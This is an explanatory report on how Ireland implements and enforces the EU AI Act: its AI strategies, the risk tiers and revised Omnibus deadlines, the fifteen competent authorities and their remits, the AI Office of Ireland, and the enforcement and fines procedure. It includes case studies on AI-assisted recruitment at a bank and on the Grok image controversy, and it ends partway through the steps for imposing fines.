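# Ireland's Department of Enterprise and its distributed enforcement of the EU AI Act

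## The Department, its AI policy and what the EU AI Act requires of Ireland

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment ("the Department") is the Irish ministry for business, investment and jobs. Until 2025 it was the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment. It has led Ireland's policy on artificial intelligence since the first national AI strategy in 2021 and is now in charge of implementing the EU AI Act there.

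The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies in every member state directly, so Ireland did not have to pass a law to create the obligations. However, each country has to provide most of the inspectors and much of the power to fine. On 4 March 2025, the Irish government decided to give this work to existing regulators, each in its own field, rather than set up a single AI regulator (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2025). Under this distributed model, fifteen bodies now share the work, and a new one, the AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann), coordinates them.

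In 2026 two ministers hold the AI brief at the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Peter Burke heads the Department, and Niamh Smyth is the junior minister, or Minister of State, for Trade Promotion, Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation. On its *Digital and AI Strategy* web page, the Department commits both to keeping Ireland a "location of choice" for investment and a hub for applied AI, and to enforcing the EU's digital rules. For practical help, firms that want to start using AI can go to Enterprise Ireland, the state agency for Irish companies, or to CeADAR, a technology centre that receives €1.9 million a year to act as the National AI Hub.

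### AI policy since 2021

Ireland launched its first AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good*, in July 2021, sixteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The whole-of-government plan had public trust as its main theme, and one of its key actions was to appoint an AI Ambassador to explain the technology to the public. The post went to Patricia Scanlon, the founder of SoapBox Labs, which makes voice technology for children. Scanlon took it up in 2022, according to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*.

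The responsible minister told the Oireachtas (2023), Ireland's parliament, that the strategy's achievements included Scanlon's first year. The minister also named the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum, where government hears from business about adopting digital technology, and a roadmap for AI standards from the National Standards Authority of Ireland. These achievements are evidence that the Department did what it had listed, but they are little help in judging whether Irish firms or public services came to use AI well.

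The AI Advisory Council took over from the Ambassador in January 2024, with Scanlon as chair. The Government of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* gives it three functions: advising the government on request, advising on subjects of its own choosing, and speaking to the public about AI. Several hundred people had applied to join. The members are independent experts from fields such as law, business, economics and civil society. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported at the launch that they serve unpaid and meet at least three times a year. The Department supplies the secretariat. The Council has since sent the government a report, *Helping to Shape Ireland's AI Future*, and by late 2024 its members had taken part in hundreds of talks, panels and interviews. Its initial two-year term ran to January 2026. The Department's strategy page, which also covers a strategy published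 after that date, still describes the Council as active.

By then the Department had already revised the strategy once. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024), usually known as the 2024 refresh, responded to the spread of generative AI and to the EU AI Act, which had entered into force that August. Among other things it promised:

- to make Ireland "a leader in the effective implementation" of the EU AI Act;
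- to open a regulatory sandbox, a setting in which companies can develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision before they sell it;
- to run a national campaign telling small and medium-sized firms about the benefits of AI.

The promise on implementation was kept best, at least at first. In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025), ministers announced that Ireland was among the first six member states to designate their authorities. The sandbox has become less urgent because the EU has moved its deadline for opening one to August 2027. The next strategy, fifteen months later, listed a very similar campaign as a new commitment.

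That next strategy is the current one, *Digital Ireland – Connecting our People, Securing our Future*, which the department of the Taoiseach (the Irish prime minister) announced on 18 February 2026 in *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026). AI no longer has its own strategy and is now part of a digital programme with 90 deliverables. The government will run the programme from the Taoiseach's department, according to the law firm William Fry's *Ireland Publishes New National Digital and AI Strategy*. The enterprise ministry keeps the business side, for which the Department of the Taoiseach's *Grow* (2026) promises an AI adoption strategy for individual sectors during 2026 and an observatory to track how ready businesses are for AI.

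Two more of the 90 commitments differ in how soon they can be judged. Ibec's *Government publishes new Digital and AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the main employers' group, lists a new AI Office, which the government delivered within five months. It also lists a target of making all key public services digital by 2030, with 90% of their use online, which cannot be assessed yet.

### The risk tiers and the timetable

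The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm their use could do. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's guide for businesses, *The EU AI Act and my organisation*, sets out four tiers of risk.

The Act prohibits practices in the top tier, such as social scoring. The next tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps an employer choose whom to hire. Companies may sell and use these systems under strict conditions. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) has to assess risks, control the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Limited-risk systems have to be transparent, so people talking to a chatbot should know that it is a machine. Most AI is in the lowest tier, which has no special duties. Lynch and Davis (2026) give the spam filter as an example in *Regulation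 of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for Irish legislators.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways, and when the rules start to apply depends on which one it is. The system may have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, critical infrastructure or border control. Or it may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by an EU product law listed in Annex I, if that law requires an outside body to check the product.

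None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, with those for products following a year later, but the EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), members voted for it by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The lawmakers explain in the recitals that they changed the dates because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and member states were late in setting up their authorities.

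| Date | What starts | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the original list of prohibited practices | No change |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; provisions on national authorities and penalties | No change |
| 2 August 2026 | General start date, including transparency duties | No change |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on "nudifier" systems and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material | New |
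| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each state to have a regulatory sandbox running | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | No change |

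Some Irish material still in circulation contains dates that differ from those in the final law. Lynch and Davis finished their briefing in June 2026, before the EU adopted the amendments, and gave 2 August 2026 as the date of the nudifier ban. They also gave two dates for the sandboxes, both different from the final one.

The last row of the table is subject to a generous exemption. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start to apply to it does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. If the provider lawfully sold even one unit before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, as long as its maker does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must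 comply by August 2030.

Besides postponing deadlines, the Omnibus adds bans and loosens other parts of the law. The new bans cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A user breaks the ban only by using the system for that purpose. Among the looser rules, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level, but must still take measures to support that understanding. AI in machinery now comes under the EU's machinery law, which is to gain equivalent requirements by August 2028.

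Irish regulators therefore start with a light workload. In December 2026 they can act against prohibited practices, chatbots that pass for people and unlabelled synthetic content. Their heaviest task, checking high-risk systems, begins a year later.

### What a member state must do

Although the obligations on companies apply directly, the EU AI Act gives each government work of its own. Lynch and Davis list the duties, and the Omnibus has altered some of them:

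- **Designate competent authorities.** Each state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market or in use and acts against breaches. It also needs at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. The state has to give them adequate money, staff and technical means. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and Ireland published its designations on 29 July.
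- **Name a single point of contact.** The Commission, other member states and the public reach the country's authorities through it.
- **Identify fundamental rights bodies.** These are public bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination. The deadline was 2 November 2024.
- **Set penalties.** States had to lay down their rules and notify them to the Commission by 2 August 2025.
- **Open a regulatory sandbox.** A state can do so alone or jointly with others, and now has until 2 August 2027.

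Ireland's record on these is more mixed than the announcement about the first six states suggests. Ireland named its regulators in a short statutory instrument, but it needed an Act of 139 sections to give them investigative powers and a system of fines. The President signed that Act, the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 ("the 2026 Act"), on 21 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline for penalty rules. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said in *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* that it would bring forward further legislation in the autumn, partly to incorporate the Omnibus.

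The Omnibus also changed Article 77, which originally let fundamental rights bodies demand documents about the high-risk uses in Annex III. The new wording removes the restriction to Annex III but requires the bodies to make requests through the market surveillance authority, which must supply the material without undue delay and, where necessary, get it from the company. The bodies keep any powers they already have under other laws to approach companies directly. But they now depend more on regulators' cooperation, which matters in Ireland because the relevant regulator could be any of several.

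### What the Commission supervises itself

The European Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office in Brussels, which is separate from the AI Office of Ireland. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other developers can build it into their own products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are a familiar example. Providers have duties on transparency and copyright, and also on cybersecurity if the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

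Under the 2024 text, the Commission's AI Office could supervise a system built on such a model if the same provider had developed both. The European Parliament and Council have now extended this role. The AI Office is exclusively competent where different companies in the same corporate group developed the model and the system, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, as designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

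Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this an expansion of the Commission's role, which is more accurate than the recitals' description of it as a refinement. National authorities do keep responsibility for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. But these exceptions cover specialised areas, while the additions to the Commission's role include the biggest consumer services on the internet.

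Two recruitment tools that look the same to a job applicant can have different supervisors. If a company builds one on its own general-purpose model, the company answers to the Commission. If a start-up builds one on a model licensed from someone else, the start-up answers to the Irish authorities. An unrelated Irish employer that uses the first company's tool also answers to the Irish authorities, because the Commission's exclusive role covers users only when they belong to the provider's group.

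The shift matters more to Ireland than to most countries. When the 2026 Act became law, Smyth described Ireland as home to many of the world's leading providers of foundation models, which are roughly the same as general-purpose AI models. The Commission now supervises these firms' models and the products the firms themselves build on them. It can inspect their premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines, which go to the EU budget. If a company does not comply, the Commission can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide annual turnover per day.

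Irish authorities still have a mostly supporting role in such cases. They must help with inspections in Ireland, and the Commission must warn them before it takes a system off the Irish market. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, the Commission must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider is based, which will sometimes be Ireland. An Irish authority that suspects a breach can send a reasoned request through the single point of contact. The Commission then has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it declines. Outside these cases, Irish authorities are responsible for systems from developers who do not own the underlying model, the areas that the exceptions reserve for national regulators, and nearly all the employers, banks, hospitals and public bodies that use AI made by somebody else.

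## Which authority supervises which AI system

When the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced the authorities, it said that a new regulatory function has to match an existing remit and fit into an existing regulatory structure. Under Ireland's distributed model, the supervisor of an AI system therefore depends on what the system is for. If a company builds the same image-recognition software into a toy and into the doors of a lift, the consumer regulator checks the toy and the health and safety regulator checks the lift.

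Article 74(3) of the EU AI Act assigns supervision of AI in products to the authority that already oversees the product, unless a member state opts out. Ireland kept this default, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the outline that preceded the Bill. This gave six regulators AI duties. The government had more freedom to choose authorities for most of the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and electricity supply, and took longer to do so.

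### How eight authorities became fifteen

When the government approved the model on 4 March 2025, it also approved a first list of eight bodies. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ministers Burke and Smyth welcome government approval of roadmap* (2025) names them:

- the Central Bank of Ireland
- the Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg)
- the Commission for Railway Regulation
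- the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission
- the Data Protection Commission
- the Health and Safety Authority
- the Health Products Regulatory Authority
- the Marine Survey Office, which is part of the Department of Transport

These bodies got their legal status from Statutory Instrument 366, the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (Irish Statute Book, 2025), which Burke signed on 25 July 2025. The regulations also gave roles to the ministers for Enterprise and for Transport, bringing the total to ten authorities.

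In the same month the government agreed to add five more: Coimisiún na Meán (the media regulator), the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the Health Service Executive (which runs the public health service), the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission. On 16 September 2025 the Department announced that Ireland had designated all fifteen.

That was premature for the last five bodies. *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model for AI Oversight*, by the law firm Matheson, distinguished the ten bodies in the statutory instrument from the five that still had to be added by amendment. The Department was still drafting that amendment in February 2026. For most of a year, the body that was to supervise AI in recruitment had been announced by a minister but not legally designated.

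The amendment came as Statutory Instrument 405 of 2026, once the 2026 Act was in operation. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's notice, *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), mentions "further bodies" without naming them. But the Workplace Relations Commission confirms its own designation in *WRC Role under EU AI Act*, and the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) lists all five as market surveillance authorities, a term it uses only for bodies designated under the amended regulations.

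The total is still fifteen, made up of thirteen market surveillance authorities and the two ministers. The February scheme would have made the AI Office of Ireland a fourteenth market surveillance authority, but the Bill published in June dropped the idea, as William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) reported. The new office therefore coordinates the regulators but doesn't supervise any AI systems itself.

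### Market surveillance authorities

The General Scheme sets out the powers that market surveillance authorities have under EU product law. They can demand technical documents, inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. If they find a breach, they can order the company to fix the product, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The EU AI Act adds some powers designed for software. An authority can ask a provider for the data it used to train and test a high-risk system. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and testing and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Under section 58 of the 2026 Act, a provider that refuses access commits an offence. An authority can also challenge a provider's classification of its own system as not high-risk, since a provider that wrongly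 classifies its system this way avoids most of the EU Act's requirements.

The table lists the remits that the Department planned in February 2026 and the ministers' roles under Statutory Instrument 366. Article and Annex numbers refer to the EU AI Act.

| Authority | What it covers | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Central Bank of Ireland | AI in regulated financial services, such as credit scoring; prohibited practices in the same field | Article 74(6); Annex III, point 5 |
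| Coimisiún na Meán | Transparency duties and some prohibited practices on online platforms, in audiovisual media and in radio | Article 50; parts of Article 5 |
| Commission for Communications Regulation | Radio equipment; digital infrastructure | Annex I, point 6; Annex III, point 2 |
| Commission for Railway Regulation | Cableways | Annex I, point 8 |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | Annex III, point 2 |
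| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Toys; protective equipment and gas appliances for domestic use | Annex I, points 2, 9 and 10 |
| Data Protection Commission | High-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes; other parts of Annex III; some prohibited practices | Article 74(8); parts of Annex III and Article 5 |
| Health and Safety Authority | Machinery, lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres; non-domestic protective equipment and gas appliances | Annex I, points 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 |
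| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medical devices and diagnostic tests | Annex I, points 11 and 12 |
| Health Service Executive | Essential public health services; emergency triage | Annex III, point 5 |
| Marine Survey Office | Recreational boats and personal watercraft | Annex I, point 3 |
| National Transport Authority | Road traffic | Annex III, point 2 |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Recruitment and management of workers; systems that infer emotions at work | Annex III, point 4; Article 5(1)(f) |
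| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Approval of assessment bodies for seven product groups | Article 28 |
| Minister for Transport | Approval of assessment bodies for boats and cableways | Article 28 |

Most of the assignments follow from what each body did before, although the railway regulator's AI remit is, less predictably, cable cars. Responsibilities can be finely divided. Three regulators share critical infrastructure, and the consumer regulator covers safety helmets for domestic use while the Health and Safety Authority covers those for work.

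The February plan also has gaps. It names no authority for AI in education, although Annex III lists education among the high-risk uses. The Department may have meant to include it in the unspecified "certain parts" of Annex III that it gave to the Data Protection Commission. It is also unclear who would handle a hotel chatbot that passes for a human receptionist, because Coimisiún na Meán's responsibility for transparency covers only platforms and media services. The AI Office of Ireland might have taken on such cases if it had kept its planned role as a market surveillance authority. However, the plan has no legal force, and the amended designation regulations determine who is responsible where the plan is vague.

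### Notifying authorities

A notifying authority supervises the bodies that assess high-risk products before sale, and does not examine the products itself.

Statutory Instrument 366 names four notifying authorities:

- **The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment**, for machinery, toys, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, pressure equipment, protective equipment and gas appliances.
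- **The Minister for Transport**, for recreational boats and cableways.
- **The Health Products Regulatory Authority**, for medical devices and diagnostic tests.
- **The Commission for Communications Regulation**, for radio equipment.

The health products and communications regulators approve the bodies that assess products and are also market surveillance authorities for those products. If an AI medical device proves dangerous, the Health Products Regulatory Authority may have to investigate it even though it passed an assessment by a body the regulator approved. This cannot happen with lifts, because the Minister approves the assessors and the Health and Safety Authority carries out market surveillance.

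### Fundamental rights bodies

Section 53 of the 2026 Act lists the nine public bodies that can obtain information about high-risk AI under Article 77 of the EU AI Act:

- An Coimisiún Toghcháin (the Electoral Commission)
- Coimisiún na Meán
- the Data Protection Commission
- the Environmental Protection Agency
- the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman
- the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission
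- the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public services
- the Ombudsman for Children
- the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces

The Government of Ireland's *EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2026) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency is one of the nine fundamental rights authorities because the EU AI Act counts environmental protection among the rights in the EU's Charter. The same guide stresses that the nine are not competent authorities and that the EU AI Act gives them no new tasks, only extra powers for their existing work. Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission are also on the list of competent authorities, so they can enforce the AI rules in their own fields and seek documents from other regulators elsewhere.

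In section 59 of the 2026 Act, the Oireachtas laid down how a request for documents can lead to a test of the system:

1. The rights body requests the documentation that the EU AI Act obliges a company to keep, and informs the market surveillance authority.
2. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has breached EU rights law, the body can send the authority a reasoned request to have the system tested. It must use the form that the Minister prescribes and give its grounds for suspecting a breach.
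3. The authority considers the request and tells the body what it proposes to do.
4. If the authority proposes testing, it has to organise the test and share the results.

The third step gives the market surveillance authority considerable control. Under the section, the authority must consider the request and reply, but it has to test only if it has itself proposed a test. A rights body that suspects discrimination may therefore depend on the technical judgement and budget of a regulator with other priorities.

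Part of the section was out of date within a week of the President's signature. It requires a rights body to inform the market surveillance authority of any document request, but the Digital Omnibus on AI routes these requests through that authority anyway. The power to request documents will also be of limited use at first, because providers of the high-risk systems in Annex III do not have to keep the documentation until December 2027.

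### A bank that screens job applicants

If an Irish bank uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, two authorities could plausibly claim the case. The Central Bank supervises the bank, and the Workplace Relations Commission supervises AI in recruitment.

If a bank uses AI to hire staff, the Workplace Relations Commission should lead. Article 74(6) of the AI Act gives the financial supervisor those high-risk systems that a regulated firm uses in direct connection with its financial services, and hiring staff is not a financial service. The General Scheme is a little ambiguous because one passage limits the Central Bank's role to regulated financial service providers, which on its own could cover everything a bank does. But the Department's division of remits refers to financial *services*, and gives employment to the Workplace Relations Commission without an exception for banks. If the same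 bank used AI to decide who gets a mortgage, the Central Bank would lead. The 2026 Act also allows the two to sign a co-operation agreement, under which one can stand back while the other acts.

The bank remains responsible even if it bought the system from a supplier. The Workplace Relations Commission advises employers that a company buying an AI system has duties as its user, and may also take on the provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies the system.

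For now, the Workplace Relations Commission can do very little about the ranking, because the high-risk rules for recruitment start in December 2027. It could act if the bank's video interviews used AI to infer applicants' emotions, which has been illegal since February 2025, but its powers even in that case are unsettled. The 2026 Act gives inspection powers to every market surveillance authority, yet the Commission says its supervision and enforcement powers will come from additional legislation.

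The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers the bank's use of applicants' personal data, and the Data Protection Commission enforces it whichever regulator leads under the EU AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the applicant can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

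In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a bank may still fall under Article 22 when a human recruiter makes every final choice but nearly always follows the AI's ranking.

A rejected applicant could therefore end up with three separate complaints:

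- A complaint under the EU AI Act, through the AI Office of Ireland's form, may lead a regulator to examine the tool, but it brings the applicant no compensation.
- A discrimination claim goes to the Workplace Relations Commission in its older role of deciding employment disputes, and can bring a personal remedy.
- A complaint about the use of personal data goes to the Data Protection Commission.

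The Workplace Relations Commission tells applicants to keep the job advertisement, correspondence, assessment results and any sign that the employer used AI. This is sensible because the same evidence could be useful in all three.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were getting its AI chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the controversy was an early test of who in Ireland would respond. In the event, the regulators relied on older laws instead of the EU AI Act:

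- **The European Commission** opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it introduced Grok's features in the EU. The Commission leads on such questions because X is a very large online platform.
- **Coimisiún na Meán** is Ireland's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, and worked with the Commission on the case in that capacity.
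- **The Data Protection Commission** announced an inquiry into X's Irish company on 17 February 2026 under the GDPR. It is looking at whether the company processed people's data lawfully and assessed the risks beforehand. The Irish regulator leads for the whole EU because of X's Dublin base.

The EU AI Act was of little use to them at that point because it did not ban AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, and its transparency duties did not start until August. Coimisiún na Meán was also one of the five authorities still waiting for a legal designation.

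The new ban has applied since 2 December 2026, but Irish regulators would not have the lead role if X did the same again. Grok is part of a very large platform, and companies in the same group developed both the chatbot and the model behind it. Either fact is enough to put the system under the Commission's supervision. Coimisiún na Meán's remit over online platforms looked substantial in the February plan, but it now covers mainly the smaller ones.

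If a small Irish developer built a "nudifier" app on someone else's model, Irish authorities would be responsible for it. It is less clear which of them would take the case, because the Department divided the remits before the EU agreed the ban. The Data Protection Commission seems the natural choice, since a picture of an identifiable person is personal data. If the app worked within an online platform, Coimisiún na Meán would also have a claim to the case.

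The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the Act into operation on 31 July, except for the two entries that include Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission in its general system of fines. Both regulators could inspect the developer and order it to stop, but neither can use that system to seek a fine until a further order brings those entries into operation.

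## The AI Office of Ireland and the path from suspicion to fine

The 2026 Act set up the AI Office of Ireland and gave the market surveillance authorities their Irish enforcement powers. It went through parliament quickly. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment published the General Scheme on 4 February 2026, and a parliamentary committee held hearings on four days between then and 13 May. The government approved the Bill on 17 June, according to the Department's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), and published it two days later. *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), an update by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives the next dates. The Dáil, the lower house, held its main debate on 24 June and finished with the Bill on 30 June. The Seanad, the upper house, took it up the next day. President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July,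 32 days after publication.

This left little time for scrutiny. On 23 June, the day before the Dáil debate, Lynch and Davis noted that the committee had not yet published its report. Neither house amended the bill, which Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) calls somewhat unusual. At least one mistake therefore became law. Section 102 requires a regulator to accept a finding that no breach took place, but it refers to section 100, which covers the size of fines, instead of section 99, which covers breaches. A court would probably read it as intended.

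### What the AI Office of Ireland does

The AI Office of Ireland came into existence on 31 July 2026, the date set in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026). Its main job is to coordinate the competent authorities so that they apply the EU AI Act consistently. It helps them share information and investigate jointly, and gives them access to technical and legal experts. The smaller authorities may benefit most from these experts, since a cableway regulator, for example, will rarely have enough AI work to justify hiring its own specialist. The AI Office of Ireland also promotes AI innovation and literacy, informs the public about its rights and advises the Minister on request.

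The Oireachtas added more specific tasks. The AI Office of Ireland must run a cooperation forum for the authorities and receive complaints from the public, which it can pass to the right Irish authority or to the European Commission's AI Office. The Irish office must tell complainants where it has sent their complaint, but the Act sets no deadline for dealing with complaints, and an authority may decide to take no action.

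Another task is the AI register, which must contain:

- every prohibited AI practice found in Ireland;
- serious incidents with high-risk systems;
- high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure;
- any other incidents or notifications that the EU AI Act requires companies or authorities to report.

The register must be "secure and accessible", but the Act does not specify whether the public can read it. It may also fill slowly. Authorities must send the AI Office of Ireland a copy of each serious incident notification, but they routinely report on prohibited practices only once a year. Most entries on high-risk systems will have to wait until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

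EU law obliges Ireland to have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2027, but under section 46 the AI Office of Ireland "may" establish one, and the section gives no date. When the Office opened, Ireland had the legal basis for a sandbox but had not set one up. The Minister can make regulations on how to select companies and on joining a sandbox in another member state. Joining one might be the quickest way to meet the deadline. Companies in the sandbox will be able to develop certain systems with personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but the Data Protection Commission must then help supervise. Companies need permission from the relevant market surveillance authority to test a high-risk system outside a sandbox.

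The AI Office of Ireland has no inspectors and cannot fine companies or order them to do anything. It coordinates other authorities but cannot give them orders or decide which should lead when two claim the same case. It still has a role in fines, because it nominates the adjudicators, assigns them to cases and can make rules for their proceedings.

The AI Office of Ireland's role as single point of contact, which it took over from the Minister, is also legally doubtful. Article 70(2) of the EU AI Act requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority, and the 2026 Act does not make the office one. William Fry concludes that Ireland will not comply with the article unless the office is designated as one. The government could have fixed this when it amended the designation regulations, but apparently did not, since the Workplace Relations Commission still counts 15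 competent authorities, the same total as without the office. In practice, the European Commission and other countries can still reach Ireland through the office, so the defect is more likely to cause embarrassment than disruption.

### Leadership, money and independence

The first chief executive of the AI Office of Ireland, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors, and was responsible there for education, innovation and AI. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, Byrne has also worked at the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, one of the authorities the office now coordinates.

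A board of seven oversees the work. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* lists them:

- Mary Doyle, the chairperson, a former deputy secretary general in the civil service
- Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin
- Michelle Kearney, an official in the Department who led the work of setting up the AI Office of Ireland
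- Siobhan Noble, chief data and AI officer at a financial services company
- Donal Rooney, an accountant and a non-executive director of Enterprise Ireland
- Alessandra Sala, senior director of AI and data science at a digital media company
- Alan Smeaton, an emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University

Ahern and Smeaton were members of the AI Advisory Council. The Act let the Minister pick the first board and chief executive directly. The Minister must fill later board vacancies from people the Public Appointments Service recommends. Members with a material interest in a matter must disclose that interest and leave the meeting, a rule that could apply to those who work in industry.

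The Act states that the AI Office of Ireland is independent, but section 11 allows the Minister to direct it to comply with government policy on AI. Three functions are exempt: coordinating the authorities, helping them cooperate and investigate jointly, and giving them access to experts. The Minister also cannot issue directions about the system of adjudication and fines.

These exemptions protect the functions closest to enforcement, but they do not expressly cover the sandbox, the AI register, the handling of complaints or the role of single point of contact. On the wording of the section, the Minister could direct the AI Office of Ireland to prioritise small Irish companies in the sandbox, for example, if that were government policy. The Minister must put any direction in writing and lay a copy before both houses of the Oireachtas, so it could not stay secret. Even in the exempt functions,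 the AI Office of Ireland must "have regard to" the government's policies.

Ministers may have more influence through funding than through directions. The Act guarantees the AI Office of Ireland neither a budget nor a number of staff. The Minister decides how much to advance each year and approves staff numbers, both with the consent of the minister for public expenditure. The Office can also borrow staff from other public bodies.

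The AI Office of Ireland's first tasks have included taking queries and complaints. The Workplace Relations Commission sends people with questions or complaints under the EU AI Act to forms on the office's website. Because the office existed for only five months of 2026, its first annual report will also cover 2027 and is not due until the middle of 2028. Its accounts are due to the state auditor sooner, by 1 April after each accounting period. Freedom-of-information requests cover only the office's records about general administration, so they will not reveal much in the meantime.

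### Notices and seizure

Enforcement starts with an authorised officer, an inspector appointed by a market surveillance authority. Officers can enter business premises, using reasonable force if necessary, and demand records and the passwords to read them. They can enter a home only with the occupier's consent or a District Court warrant.

An officer who suspects a breach has several ways to stop it before anyone considers a fine:

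| Measure | When an officer can use it | Time to appeal | Effect during an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contravention notice | Suspected breach of the transparency rules or of the main duties of providers, importers, distributors or users | 14 working days | On hold until the court decides |
| Prohibition notice | Suspected prohibited practice, or a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest | 7 working days | Stays in force unless the court suspends it |
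| Seizure | A product that appears to present a risk | 14 working days | The officer keeps the product but cannot destroy it |
| Notice to remove online content | A serious risk that nothing else will eliminate | 14 working days | Stays in force unless the court suspends it |

A prohibition notice can take effect as soon as the company receives it. If a product endangers people even when they use it properly, the officer can also ask the District Court for a forfeiture order, which transfers the product to the authority.

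The criminal penalties for ignoring these notices are oddly uneven. A person who defies a notice to remove online content faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €250,000. For defying a prohibition notice, which may concern a practice the EU has banned, the maximum is six months in prison and a "class A" fine of €5,000. That fine is trivial for a large company. A prohibition notice has force mainly because officers can withdraw or seize the product themselves and the High Court can order the company to stop.

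### From suspicion to fine

For the larger penalties, known as administrative fines, most authorities have to follow the procedure in Part 6 of the Act. The Oireachtas made it long, with an independent adjudicator in the middle and a judge at the end:

1. **The officer serves a notice of suspected non-compliance.** It sets out the grounds and the evidence, and gives the company a period to reply. The Act sets no minimum for this period. The authority may publish the notice, so the public can learn of the suspicion before anyone has ruled on it.
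2. **The officer refers the case.** This requires the authority's consent. The AI Office of Ireland then assigns the next available adjudicator on a numbered register, so neither side can choose who decides.
3. **The company makes its case.** It has at least 30 working days to send written submissions. The adjudicator can demand documents and answers from both sides, and may hold an oral hearing if that is the only way to settle a dispute about the facts.
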